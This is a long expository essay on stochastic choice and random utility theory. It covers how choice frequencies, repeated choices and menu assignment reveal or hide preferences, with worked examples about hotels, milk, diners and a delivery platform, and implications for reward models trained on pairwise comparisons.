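In 2006, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that choice frequencies reveal the whole distribution of preferences when the options are lotteries over a fixed set of prizes and everyone maximises expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes.

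Let the prizes be $0, $30, $60 and $100, and set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $100 at 1. Two numbers, u₃₀ and u₆₀, then describe each person's attitude to risk. Offered $30 for certain or a chance t of winning $100, she takes the $30 if u₃₀ is greater than t. By varying t, an experimenter can find the distribution of u₃₀ across people, and likewise for u₆₀. But the experimenter still doesn't know which values of u₃₀ go with which values of u₆₀, which is the difficulty Fishburn's example raised.

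Lotteries avoid this problem because a single choice can depend on both u₃₀ and u₆₀, the utilities of $30 and $60 on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1. Suppose a person has a lottery that gives each of the four prizes a 25 per cent chance. They are offered a trade that adds one percentage point to the chance of $30 and one to the chance of $60, takes t points from the chance of $100, and adjusts the chance of $0 so that the total stays at 100 per cent. The person refuses if u₃₀ + u₆₀ is less than t. This trade can be used to compare two populations in which u₃₀ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 and u₆₀ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8.

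| Population | Half the people | Other half | Accept when t = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low goes with low | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 50% |
| Low goes with high | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 0% |

Trades in other proportions reveal the distributions of other weighted sums of u₃₀ and u₆₀. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, the distributions of all such sums determine the joint distribution of u₃₀ and u₆₀. The same argument works with any number of prizes.

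People often depart from expected utility, so Lin asked whether the result holds for other preferences. It holds if people are also averse to disappointment, meaning they give extra weight to prizes worth less to them than the lottery as a whole. Under weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight that can exaggerate or reduce the effect of its probability, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. For the broader class of "betweenness" preferences, under which a mixture of two lotteries is never better than both or worse than both, the result fails even with three prizes. Lin's counterexample swaps two people's preferences over the poorer lotteries and leaves their preferences over the better ones unchanged, just as Fishburn swapped the lower parts of two rankings.

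Disappointment aversion adds only one number per person to expected utility, but Lin doubts that this explains why uniqueness still holds, because an earlier result established uniqueness for a model with infinitely many parameters. It is not yet clear what the models for which it holds have in common. These results do not help a booking site much, since hotels are not lotteries with known odds.

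### Following people across menus

When nobody can justify such assumptions, the alternative is to record several choices by each person. Few may be needed, as Lin (2020), *Random Non-Expected Utility*, shows for weighted expected utility with three prizes. In that model, choice frequencies do not identify the distribution of preferences unless everyone agrees on which prizes are better and prefers higher chances of them. Without that assumption, a person's choices from three menus, each with two lotteries, are enough when recorded for everyone.

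Following individual people can also uncover menu effects that cancel out across a group. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, use an old example of a diner who chooses chicken over steak, but orders steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu. If another diner does the opposite, the pair's orders are split evenly between chicken and steak on both menus.

| Menu | Always prefers chicken | Always prefers steak | Frogs' legs favour steak | Frogs' legs favour chicken |
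|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak | Chicken | Steak | Chicken | Steak |
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | Chicken | Steak | Steak | Chicken |

If half the diners always prefer chicken and half always prefer steak, each dish gets half the orders from both menus. The totals are the same if changing the menu moves half the diners from chicken to steak and the other half from steak to chicken. These totals satisfy regularity and every Block-Marschak inequality, although no diner in the second case has a stable ranking. Offering the same diners both menus would distinguish the cases, because diners would switch dishes only in the second.

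Uneven totals limit how many diners could be switching. If chicken gets 51 per cent of orders from both menus, the diners who always prefer chicken must outnumber those who always prefer steak by two percentage points, because equal numbers must switch in each direction. So at least 2 per cent of diners have a stable preference for chicken, but the other 98 per cent could all be switching because of the frogs' legs. If chicken gets 80 per cent, at least 60 per cent of diners must have a stable preference. Caliari and Petri show that frequencies fitting the logit model are always compatible with some people having no stable ranking. So although a violation of regularity is good evidence of a menu effect, an auditor can infer rather little about individuals from its absence.

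Joint records also allow stricter tests. *Correlated choice* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Turansick, 2024) examines pairs of choices, made either by two people or by one person at two dates. It starts from a condition called marginality, which requires that how often someone chooses x from one menu not depend on what the other menu contains. It shows that data can satisfy marginality and still not come from any population in which each choice depends only on its own menu. So frequencies that look unremarkable one menu at a time can conflict with stable preferences when considered jointly.

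A Luce model can also give each pair of choices its own weight. If that model satisfies marginality, the two choices must be statistically independent. A traveller who picked the quiet hotel in the centre would then be no more likely than anyone else to pick the quiet one in the suburbs, so the model cannot represent travellers with fixed tastes. Dynamic random utility theories deal with the further complications that arise when one choice follows another.

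### Comparisons of two

Many value learners see only pairs, and pairs can at least show that the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Write L(x, y) for the log-odds of choosing x over y. If each option has a single score, L(x, y) is the difference between two scores, so going round any three options gives

L(x, y) + L(y, z) + L(z, x) = 0.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a measure built from these triangles, which is zero exactly when some set of scores fits the probabilities. Suppose people choose x over y, and y over z, 73 per cent of the time each. Both choices have log-odds of about 1, so if scores fit, people would choose x over z with log-odds of about 2, or 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds around the triangle sum to about 1 instead of 0, and no scores fit, even though the order x, y, z is consistent.

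A cycle in choice frequencies can have more than one cause. Suppose a third of people hold each of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. Then two thirds choose x over y, two thirds choose y over z and two thirds choose z over x, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. One person with cyclic preferences who follows them two thirds of the time would produce the same frequencies. Only a stronger cycle, in which the three probabilities add up to more than 2, would rule out a mixture of rankings, because any ranking agrees with at most two of the three comparisons.

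Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove a related result for any single menu, including a pair, as the values of its options change. They consider people who judge each option against the others on the menu, which can make their preferences nontransitive, and who choose options in proportion to how strongly they favour them. Provided that improving an option raises its share in a sufficiently regular way, these people behave exactly like someone who gives each option a value of its own, v(x), and sets her choice probabilities p(x) to maximise

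Σ v(x)p(x) − C(p),

where C is a cost that leads her to spread her choices. This transitive model is broader than the usual random utility models, and on larger menus it allows an improvement in one option to raise another's share. Since the two descriptions always agree on choices from that menu, Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest looking at other evidence, such as decision times or brain imaging.

Repeated answers from the same people can help too. *Is Complexity the Problem?* examines an experiment in which people chose between pairs of 17 snacks. The overall percentages did not fit a model with one value per snack. Either some pairs were harder to compare or people had different tastes, and the percentages could not show which. But the experiment also included yes-or-no questions that each person answered ten times. Of 31 people, 26 answered each of two such questions the same way all ten times,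 and their answers included all four combinations of yes and no. So tastes were stable and differed between people, which makes differing tastes a much more credible explanation for the percentages.

### Correlated utilities

Pairs also conceal how utilities go together. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and their co-authors studied this with the correlated probit model, in which the utilities of all the options follow a joint bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is then

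P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / σ_xy),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, μ_x and μ_y are the average utilities, and σ_xy is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Each pair supplies one number. With three options there are three pairs, but the model has four unknowns even after we fix its arbitrary zero and scale. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit any set of pairwise probabilities.

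Suppose a train and two buses have utilities with the same average and variance, and only the two buses' utilities are correlated with each other.

| Correlation between the buses | Any option against any other | Train's share when all three run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

A learner given only choices between pairs will find a 50 per cent split for every pair, so it cannot tell these cases apart. The choice frequencies when all three options are offered would distinguish them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the averages and correlations in the model, however many options there are, and give a practical method for estimating them.

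Correlations between tastes let a chatbot infer from a user's liking for one brief answer that she will like another. A method that uses these correlations improved such personalisation on several real datasets. The proof, however, assumes that tastes are normally distributed. Fishburn's two populations choose with the same frequencies from every menu of three, even though their preferences differ, so in general best-of-three data cannot fully determine how tastes are related.

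### What this means for reward models

Reward models are usually trained on anonymous comparisons pooled from many annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) stresses that such data cannot reveal the average reward when annotators' preferences differ. Suppose half of the annotators' choices favour answer x over answer y. Everyone might be indifferent, in which case the average difference in reward is zero. Or 60 per cent might prefer x by a reward difference of 1.5, while 40 per cent prefer y by 3.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this second population would also choose x half the time, but its average reward favours y by about 0.6. Swapping x and y gives a third population with the same choice frequencies and an average reward that favours x.

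The same paper examines direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When annotators' preferences differ, DPO ranks answers by something close to a Borda count, which reflects how often each answer wins its comparisons but not how strongly people prefer it.

Disagreement is ambiguous in another way if annotators must always pick a side. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether a split reflects lasting differences between people or answers that they would have called a tie. A split of 60 to 40 in favour of x might mean that 60 per cent of annotators prefer x, or that 20 per cent prefer x and the other 80 per cent have no preference and pick at random. Letting annotators answer "about the same" would help to distinguish these cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites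 work arguing that binary labels can be insufficient when groups differ in unobserved ways, and that developers need ternary or other richer feedback.

Pairs also never show how people choose between x and y when a third option d is available, and this is their most important limitation for studying menu effects. A reward model could predict every pair perfectly even if its annotators were highly susceptible to decoys. Collecting rankings of four answers and breaking each into six pairs doesn't help, because the labels would include any decoy effect but the pairs would no longer show which other answers the annotator saw.

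Adding best-of-three choices reveals strong decoy effects. The method of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues calculates the share of people with the ranking d, x, y by subtracting x's share of the three-way choices from its share against y alone. If d raises x's share, the result is negative, as it was for the hotels. Weaker effects could still distort the learned preferences. Suppose d makes x look better and draws a few people away from y, but leaves x's share unchanged. The correlated probit model could account for this by treating d and y as similar, and its estimate of people's tastes would then include an effect of the menu.

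## What a person's past choices reveal about change

Records that follow the same people over time can reveal changes that totals hide. Suppose there are three groups of travellers, and each traveller books either hotel X or hotel Y once a month for four months. In the loyal group, half always book X and half always book Y. The converts each switch hotels exactly once, half from X to Y and half from Y to X, and are equally likely to switch after the first, second or third booking. The coin-tossers pick at random every month.

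| | Loyal | Converts | Coin-tossers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book X in any given month | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Book the same hotel in the first two months | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Book the same hotel in the first and last months | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Change hotel more than once | 0% | 0% | 50% |

*Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) offers one way to analyse such sequences. In its model, each person has her own fixed probability p of choosing an option under given conditions. Two rounds of choices can distinguish the loyal group from the coin-tossers, which one round cannot do. If each person's choices are independent across rounds, the share of people who choose X both times is the average of p², which is 1/2 for the loyal group and 1/4 for the coin-tossers.

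The converts do not fit this model, in which each person has a fixed probability p of booking X and chooses independently each month. A third of them book X in both of the first two months, which would suggest that p differs moderately between people. But none of them book X in both the first month and the last. Under the model, the share who do so would be the average of p², which is at least 1/4 when the average of p is 1/2. The model also implies that the order of a person's bookings carries no information, so X, X, Y, Y must be exactly as common as X, Y, X, Y. If one order is more common, something differed between bookings, possibly the traveller's tastes, her circumstances, or the effect of her own earlier choices.

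### Past choices as evidence

A past choice can predict a later one without having caused it. Suppose half of a shop's customers buy brand x milk 90 per cent of the time and the other half buy it 10 per cent of the time, regardless of what they bought before. Of the people who bought x last week, nine in ten belong to the first half, so 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of them buy x this week, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Last week's purchase predicts this week's only because it is evidence of which half a customer belongs to.

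Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, worked out the general theory of such patterns. In their model, dynamic random utility, a person's utilities can change in any way from one period to the next and can be related over time. The person knows her utilities but the analyst sees only her choices, so the probability that she picks x from menu A₁ after picking y from menu A₀ is

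P(U₁(x) is the highest in A₁ | U₀(y) was the highest in A₀).

An American who voted Republican in 2016 was more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than one who had voted Democrat, because political preferences tend to last. In the basic model, past choices have no effect on current utility, so all history dependence comes from what those choices reveal about the person's preferences.

### A brand that customers saw but did not buy

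This assumption has testable consequences. Suppose stores A and B have customers with the same tastes, which change over time in the same way. Both sell a non-organic milk, x, and an organic one, y, for two weeks. Store B also sells another organic brand, z, but only in the first week. The figures below come from slides on *Dynamic Random Utility* by Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki.

| Bought in the first week | Store A: share of customers | Store A: of these, bought x in the second week | Store B: share of customers | Store B: of these, bought x in the second week |
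|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| y | 20% | 60% | 15% | 65% |
| z | not sold | | 5% | 45% |

Adding z did not change x's share, so under the model, people who bought x must behave identically afterwards at both stores, as they do here. Frick and colleagues call this condition contraction history independence. In symbols, if A₀ is part of a larger menu B₀ and P(x | A₀) = P(x | B₀), then later choices must have the same probabilities after picking x from A₀ as after picking x from B₀.

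Anyone who buys x when all three brands are on sale would also buy it if z were missing. The x-buyers at store B therefore match some or all of the x-buyers at store A, and since each group makes up 80 per cent of its store's customers, they match all of them. The two groups have the same tastes in the first week, so they must have the same pattern of tastes in the second.

The y-buyers at the two stores need not match, because z attracted some people who would otherwise have bought y. But the share of all customers who buy an organic brand and then x has to be the same at both stores. It is 12 per cent at store A (20 per cent × 60 per cent) and also 12 per cent at store B (15 per cent × 65 per cent plus 5 per cent × 45 per cent).

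Suppose instead that only 80 per cent of store B's x-buyers bought x again. They had the same tastes as store A's x-buyers, made the same purchase and faced the same menu in the second week. The only difference is that they had seen z and not bought it, so seeing z must have affected what they did later. Psychologists call one such influence the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something because they have encountered it.

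The inference depends on the stores having similar customers, which an experimenter could ensure by deciding at random who sees z. It also depends on z having no menu effect in the first week. If z led some customers to switch from x to y and as many to switch from y to x, x's share would stay at 80 per cent but different people would be buying it. The later choices of x's buyers could then differ between stores even if seeing z had no influence beyond the first week.

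A violation also does not show what kind of influence z had. Customers may have acquired a taste for organic milk, or they may have learned from z's price that y was cheap. Comparing one later choice cannot show how long the influence lasts either, because a difference in the second week may disappear by the third. To find a lasting change of preference, a researcher would have to keep offering x and y for as long as the change is claimed to last.

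Passing the test is weak evidence that z had no effect. Seeing z might make some x-buyers more loyal and others less so, leaving the average at 90 per cent, or it might affect only people who bought y.

In real data, x's share will rarely stay exactly the same. Frick and colleagues show that if the two shares are close, later behaviour must be close too. For example, if adding z lowers x's share from 80 to 78 per cent, the people who stopped choosing x make up a fortieth of the original x-buyers, so the later percentages can differ by at most 2.5 points.

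### Parents who choose their own menu

Past choices also sort people into different menus. Frick and colleagues imagine two schools. Parents at school 2 can keep a child at home after lessons or pay for a private centre. Parents at school 1 have the same options plus a cheaper programme. Because different parents chose each school, 30 per cent could choose the private centre at school 1 and 20 per cent at school 2 even if preferences are stable. Comparing the two schools directly would suggest that adding an option raised the private centre's share, which would violate regularity. Regularity and the other conditions on random utility apply only among people with the same history.

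When a lottery allocates places, parents who applied to school 1 and lost have the same tastes, on average, as those who won. Their choices at school 2 therefore show what school 1's parents would do without the cheaper programme. Another of the model's axioms, linear history independence, justifies this inference. A parent who maximises expected utility and prefers school 1 also prefers any chance of a place there to no chance, so applying reveals the same thing about her tastes whether the odds are good or bad.

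### Testing whole sequences

Contraction history independence applies only when the added option leaves another option's share unchanged. *Dynamic Random Choice* (Li, 2022) uses marginal consistency, which applies more widely. Like the marginality condition for pairs of choices, it requires that the menu in one period not change the combined pattern of choices in the other periods. The condition holds in the milk example because 84 per cent of all customers buy x in the second week at both stores.

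Li also extends the Block-Marschak inequalities to sequences of choices, where they require that no combination of rankings across periods have a negative share of people. If every period except perhaps the last has only three options, some population with changing rankings fits any data that satisfy both these inequalities and marginal consistency. With more options, data can satisfy both conditions even though no such population fits them.

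Sequences of choices can reveal menu effects that cancel out in the totals, like the effect of frogs' legs on the diners. Suppose a site offers X and Y to everyone in January, and half the travellers book each. In June it adds the decoy D for a random half of them. Travellers who don't see D all repeat their January choice, and those who see it all switch between X and Y. X and Y therefore each get half the bookings in both months, with or without D. But the share of travellers who book X and then Y is zero without D and a half with it, which violates regularity among the people who booked X in January.

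Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, developed a statistical test for such cases. It makes no assumption about the form of people's utilities or how they are related over time, but it does assume that the distribution of utilities does not depend on the sequence of menus people face. A site that changes people's tastes through what it shows them would break that assumption, so data could fail the test because of either an ordinary menu effect or a change in tastes caused by the menus.

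The test covered 2,135 people who had chosen between pairs of lotteries online. No fixed utility could explain the choices of 8 per cent of them, but the test did not reject dynamic random utility. This does not show that the 8 per cent changed their preferences, because the model lets people adopt a new ranking before every question and so can account for a careless answer as easily as a change of mind. A version of the model that required everyone to maximise expected utility did not fit the data.

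One person's choices can never contradict the model, because any sequence of choices is possible if her preferences may change freely between dates. The test can detect violations of the model by comparing the choices of many people who faced different menus.

### Learning about fixed tastes

Suppose travellers book different hotels in June than they did in January. They may have learned more about the hotels, like the traveller who read about the nightclub, or their tastes may have changed. Frick and colleagues show that two patterns in repeated choices are relevant to explaining such changes.

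The first pattern, inertia, requires that some of the people who chose X when Y was available choose X again when offered just X and Y. In the model, learning about fixed tastes can explain the choices exactly when this condition holds, because sound beliefs do not change in a predictable direction. Suppose a traveller expects to enjoy X one unit more than Y. News may raise or lower that estimate, but her possible later estimates must still average one, so at least some of them must favour X.

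Persistence is a different condition, and neither condition implies the other. It requires that people who chose X before be at least as likely to choose it now as people who chose something else, as long as the new menu adds no options. Frick and colleagues prove that this holds if and only if people's tastes may change but a person is more likely to end up near any given taste when they started there.

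| Book X later, having booked X | Book X later, having booked Y | Inertia | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 0% | 0% | No | Yes |

Learning can produce the middle row, even though most people switch. Suppose everyone initially prefers the same hotel by one unit. Each person then has a 60 per cent chance of learning something that puts the other hotel ahead by one unit, and a 40 per cent chance of learning something that puts the favourite ahead by four. The average of the later estimates is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, which matches the initial preference, as it should. In the last row everyone abandons X, which fits a change of taste but not this kind of learning.

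Most brand data probably resemble the top row, which fits both explanations. The test for learning is also lenient, because even one loyal customer in a thousand is enough to satisfy inertia. The converts at the start still fail it, since nobody who booked X in the first month booked it in the last. Even then, concluding that tastes changed requires assuming that people's beliefs are sound and that news reaches them independently. If a nightclub opens next to X and every traveller hears about it, they may all stop booking X at once even though their tastes haven't changed.

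Another test is to ask people to commit to their choices in advance. Someone who is learning about fixed tastes would never commit to X this month and Y next month if she could have X both times or Y both times, because if she now thinks X is better, she expects to think so next month too. Someone who does commit to X and then Y either expects her tastes to change or has a taste for variety, which the model leaves out.

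### How quickly a past choice loses its value as evidence

Frick and colleagues also studied people who move among a finite number of tastes and whose odds of switching from one to another are the same every period. Under a mild technical condition, persistence then implies that each period a person keeps her taste with probability α and otherwise draws one at random from the population, possibly the one she already had.

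Suppose α is one half and 80 per cent of people prefer milk x at any time. The table shows how often people would buy x later, depending on what they bought at the start.

| Weeks later | Bought x at the start | Bought y at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 70% |

The gap between the two groups halves every week. If people had fixed tastes and chose with some noise, the gap would be the same after three weeks as after one. So a decline in how well past choices predict later ones is evidence that something about people is changing, though it may be a passing mood rather than a lasting change of preference.

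Frick and colleagues acknowledge that this process is a strict form of persistence. When a person's taste changes, she is no more likely to move to a similar taste than to a very different one, unless the similar one is more common. Real tastes may well drift more gradually.

### When a choice affects the next one

A past choice can affect later choices as well as reveal a taste. A stay at X may make a traveller fond of it, or teach her that the beds are good. The economist James Heckman stressed in 1981 that analysts should distinguish this effect, called state dependence, from lasting differences between people, since both lead people to repeat their choices. Frick and colleagues note that the same distinction is central to the dispute over the free-choice experiments.

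Chance can separate what a choice reveals about a person from the effect of what she then consumes. Suppose travellers book a "mystery hotel" that is equally likely to be X or Y. They have all made the same choice, so it reveals the same thing about those who get X as about those who get Y. If the people sent to X later book it more often than those sent to Y, the stay itself caused the difference. Frick and colleagues assume as an axiom of their basic model that there is no such difference. In an extension, they let utility depend on past consumption, so the history must record both what the person chose and what she got.

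Most data contain no such lottery, so economists rely on a model. Write 1 for a booking of X and 0 for a booking of Y. In the logit model with personal effects, the probability that a person books X is

F(a + g) if she booked X last time, and F(a) if she booked Y, where F(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)).

The number a is her personal effect, which measures how much she likes X compared with Y and differs from person to person. The coefficient g is the same for everyone and measures state dependence. If g is zero, the last booking has no influence.

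Comparing how often people repeat a choice would mix the two up, as it would with the milk buyers' 82 and 18 per cent. Estimating a separate a for each person also fails when each person makes only a few choices, because the errors in those estimates distort the estimate of g, however many people there are. Econometricians call this the incidental parameter problem.

The solution is to compare two orders of the same choices. Take people who start with X and then follow either 1, 1, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 0. Given the first booking, the probabilities are

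P(1, 1, 0, 0) = F(a + g) × (1 − F(a + g)) × (1 − F(a))

P(1, 0, 1, 0) = (1 − F(a + g)) × F(a) × (1 − F(a + g)).

Dividing the first by the second, one factor of 1 − F(a + g) cancels and leaves

[F(a + g) / (1 − F(a + g))] / [F(a) / (1 − F(a))] = exp(a + g) / exp(a) = exp(g).

The personal effect cancels out, so the sequence 1, 1, 0, 0 is exp(g) times as likely as 1, 0, 1, 0 for every person. It is therefore also exp(g) times as common in the population, however tastes vary and however they influenced the first booking. If g is 1, the ratio is about 2.7.

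| Personal effect | Follow 1, 1, 0, 0 after starting with X | Follow 1, 0, 1, 0 after starting with X | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −2 (prefers Y) | 17.3% | 6.4% | 2.7 |
| a = 2 (prefers X) | 0.54% | 0.20% | 2.7 |

The table also shows that many people contribute nothing to the comparison, which is a drawback of this method. If 1,000 travellers produce 60 sequences of the first kind and 30 of the second, the estimate of g is ln(60/30), or about 0.69, with a standard error of √(1/60 + 1/30), or about 0.22. The calculation leaves out the travellers who booked the same hotel every time.

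### How much a past choice matters

Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021) point out in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that g reveals the direction of state dependence but almost nothing about its size. If g is 1, having booked X last time raises the chance of booking it again by 23 percentage points for someone with a = 0, but by only one point for someone with a = 4, who nearly always books X anyway. So we need the average effect over everyone. Many economists had thought that short records could not identify this average, because they do not reveal the distribution of personal effects.

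Aguirregabiria and Carro proved that four periods are enough. For one person the effect is F(a + g) − F(a), which equals

(exp(g) − 1) × F(a) × (1 − F(a + g)).

The last two factors are her chance of moving from Y to X and her chance of moving from X to Y. Their product is the probability that she switches away from her starting hotel and then straight back, whichever hotel she started with. The average effect is therefore exp(g) − 1 times the share of people whose first three bookings are 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1. If exp(g) is 2 and 10 per cent of people have one of these sequences, having booked X last time raises the chance of booking X this time by 10 percentage points on average. If the model is correct, a trial that assigned the previous hotel at random would give the same figure.

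Habit, a saved payment card and what the traveller learned during her stay would all raise g, so such an effect need not be a change of preference. The effect also fades quickly in this model, because only the most recent booking directly affects the next one. For the person with a = 0 and g = 1, a booking of X raises the chance of X by 23 percentage points at the next booking, 5 at the one after, and 1 at the third. Aguirregabiria and Carro also show how to estimate the average effect several periods ahead, and extend their results to models in which how long a person has stuck with an option matters.

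### What can imitate state dependence

The comparison of sequences assumes that each person's a stays the same, that random influences are independent from one booking to the next, and that the menu does not change. In every row of the next table, past choices have no influence, so the right answer is zero.

| What happens | Share with 1, 1, 0, 0 | Share with 1, 0, 1, 0 | Estimated g |
|---|---|---|---|
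| Half the people choose X 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0 |
| People keep their taste with probability ½, otherwise draw X or Y at random | 7.0% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| Everyone changes hotel once, like the converts | 16.7% | 0% | Infinite |
| A decoy raises X's share from 50% to 60% in the first two months, then disappears | 9% | 6% | 0.4 |

The method works well for fixed differences between people, which it was designed to remove, but it misclassifies everything else in the table as state dependence. The converts are the most worrying case for an auditor, because a single lasting change of preference looks like an extremely strong habit.

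More data will not resolve the second row, because tastes that last for a while give every sequence the same probability as a population of identical people with a = −1.1 and g = 2.2. In both cases, a person who last booked X books it again 75 per cent of the time, and a person who last booked Y switches to X 25 per cent of the time. Changing the menu would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose X is full for a month and everyone has to book Y. The next month, half of the travellers will book X if tastes merely last, but only a quarter will if the last booking matters. State dependence therefore violates marginal consistency, as an earlier menu affects later choices by changing what people consumed.

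Analysts can adjust for observed menu changes, such as changes in price, but only if the person's past choices did not cause them. If a site moves X to the top of the page for anyone who has just booked it, the estimate of g will include the effect of that move. The exact cancellation also depends on the logit formula.

### More than two options

With several options, some comparisons of sequences still work. Suppose households choose among soft drinks A, B and C, and buying A last time adds g_A to the utility of A. If nothing else changes, the sequence A, A, B, C is exp(g_A) times as common as A, B, A, C. But prices usually change. Reordering the purchases then pairs different past purchases with different prices, so the personal effects no longer cancel. An earlier method avoided this by comparing people whose circumstances were the same in certain periods, which makes the estimates less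 precise.

*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) introduces a way to use everyone's choices. The method works as follows for three purchases after a known starting brand.

1. In reality the household makes purchase 1 at the first month's prices, purchase 2 at the second month's and purchase 3 at the third month's. Each depends on the one before.
2. Imagine instead that it makes purchase 2 first, at the first month's prices. It then makes purchase 1 at the third month's prices, and finally purchase 3 at the second month's.
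3. For any given set of purchases, the imaginary process and the real one have different probabilities, but household tastes cancel from the ratio between them. Call this ratio S. It depends only on prices, past purchases and the coefficients that the analyst wants to estimate.
4. Both processes begin with the same starting brand and the same prices. Purchase 2 in the imaginary process is therefore brand A exactly as often as purchase 1 is in the real one.

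Multiplying real probabilities by S turns them into imaginary ones, so the last step gives an equation that contains no household tastes:

average of S × (1 if purchase 2 is A, otherwise 0) = share of households whose purchase 1 is A.

The same holds for every brand, and the analyst looks for coefficients that satisfy all the equations. With two options and no price changes, this gives the comparison of 1, 1, 0, 0 with 1, 0, 1, 0. Dano and colleagues show that such equations generally require at least three periods after the first. With four options and five periods, there are 524 independent equations for each starting choice, but researchers normally use only a few. When Dano and colleagues applied the method to soft drinks, they found it important to allow for lasting differences between households when estimating state dependence.

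As before, the model assumes that each household's tastes are fixed, that random influences are independent over time, and that past purchases do not affect future prices. For a given household on a given date, it also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which can fail when the menu includes decoys or near-identical drinks.

### Preferences that respond to other people's

A person's preferences may also respond to what other people seem to want. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) gives the example of investors who watch the market. Their trades reveal something about the general appetite for risk, which affects how much risk each investor wants to take.

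In Pramanik's model, an option's utility depends on the person's own state and on the distribution of preferences that observers infer from behaviour. That distribution can also affect how each person's state changes over time. In dynamic random utility models, the inferred distribution is only an estimate and doesn't influence anyone. Pramanik proves that if it influences current or later choices, no dynamic random utility model can reproduce the full set of choice probabilities.

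The theorem assumes a lot about the data. The menus must be rich enough to reveal any difference in how people rank the options or in the mix of preferences. The data must also show how people would choose if the inferred distribution changed while the actual mix of preferences stayed the same, and vice versa. In the model's equilibrium, neither changes without the other, because the inferred distribution is by definition the distribution of preferences given what observers have seen.

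To tell whether investors' preferences change on their own or in response to one another, an experimenter might give randomly chosen investors different reports about the mood of the market. Even with ideal data, the analyst would learn how choices respond and how the mix of preferences changes over time, but not the equations behind them. A booking site with only its ordinary records could not use the theorem to make the same distinction for its travellers.

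## When the system chooses the menu

Another weakness of a booking site's ordinary records is that the site usually decides which hotels each traveller sees. Most tests of choice compare menus. A test of regularity, for instance, compares X's share with and without D on the list. The comparison measures the effect of D only if the same mix of people saw both lists. In *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, the economist Kai Wang calls this assumption a hidden randomised trial, because the theory treats menus as if they were assigned by lottery. Economists call menu assignment endogenous when the menu a person gets is related to her preferences.

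Personalised systems deliberately show people things they are likely to choose, which makes menu assignment endogenous. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much this matters at Netflix. A user to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no such recommendation. In the paper's model, 51 per cent of that gap comes from tastes the first user already had, and 42 per cent arises because recommendations have more effect on the people Netflix targets with them. The remaining 7 per cent is the effect a recommendation would have on any user.

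### A sushi restaurant that nobody wants

Wang's main example is a delivery platform in a city with two restaurants, Aki, which sells sushi, and Bella Napoli, which sells pizza. A new restaurant, Chiyo, sells expensive sushi that nobody orders online. Half the users are sushi lovers, who prefer Aki to Bella Napoli, and the other half are pizza lovers, who prefer Bella Napoli to Aki. Both groups rank Chiyo last.

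To find customers for Chiyo, the platform adds it to the feeds of people who seem to like sushi. Because its guesses are imperfect and it experiments a little, a sushi lover has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the longer feed, and a pizza lover has a 10 per cent chance. With 1,000 users, the orders are as follows.

| Feed | Sushi lovers, who all order from Aki | Pizza lovers, who all order from Bella Napoli | Aki's share |
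|---|---|---|---|
| Aki, Bella Napoli | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Aki, Bella Napoli, Chiyo | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Chiyo influenced no one's choice, and Aki would have received half the orders if everyone had seen the same feed, whichever feed that was. But these figures look like a large attraction effect, because Chiyo resembles Aki, nobody chooses Chiyo, and Aki's share is nine times as high when Chiyo is there. A Luce learner that compared the two feeds would estimate that Aki had gained 4.4 units of utility relative to Bella Napoli.

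The difference disappears within each group, because sushi lovers always order from Aki and pizza lovers never do. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when a pattern in combined data vanishes or reverses within groups. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) analyses recommender data in these terms.

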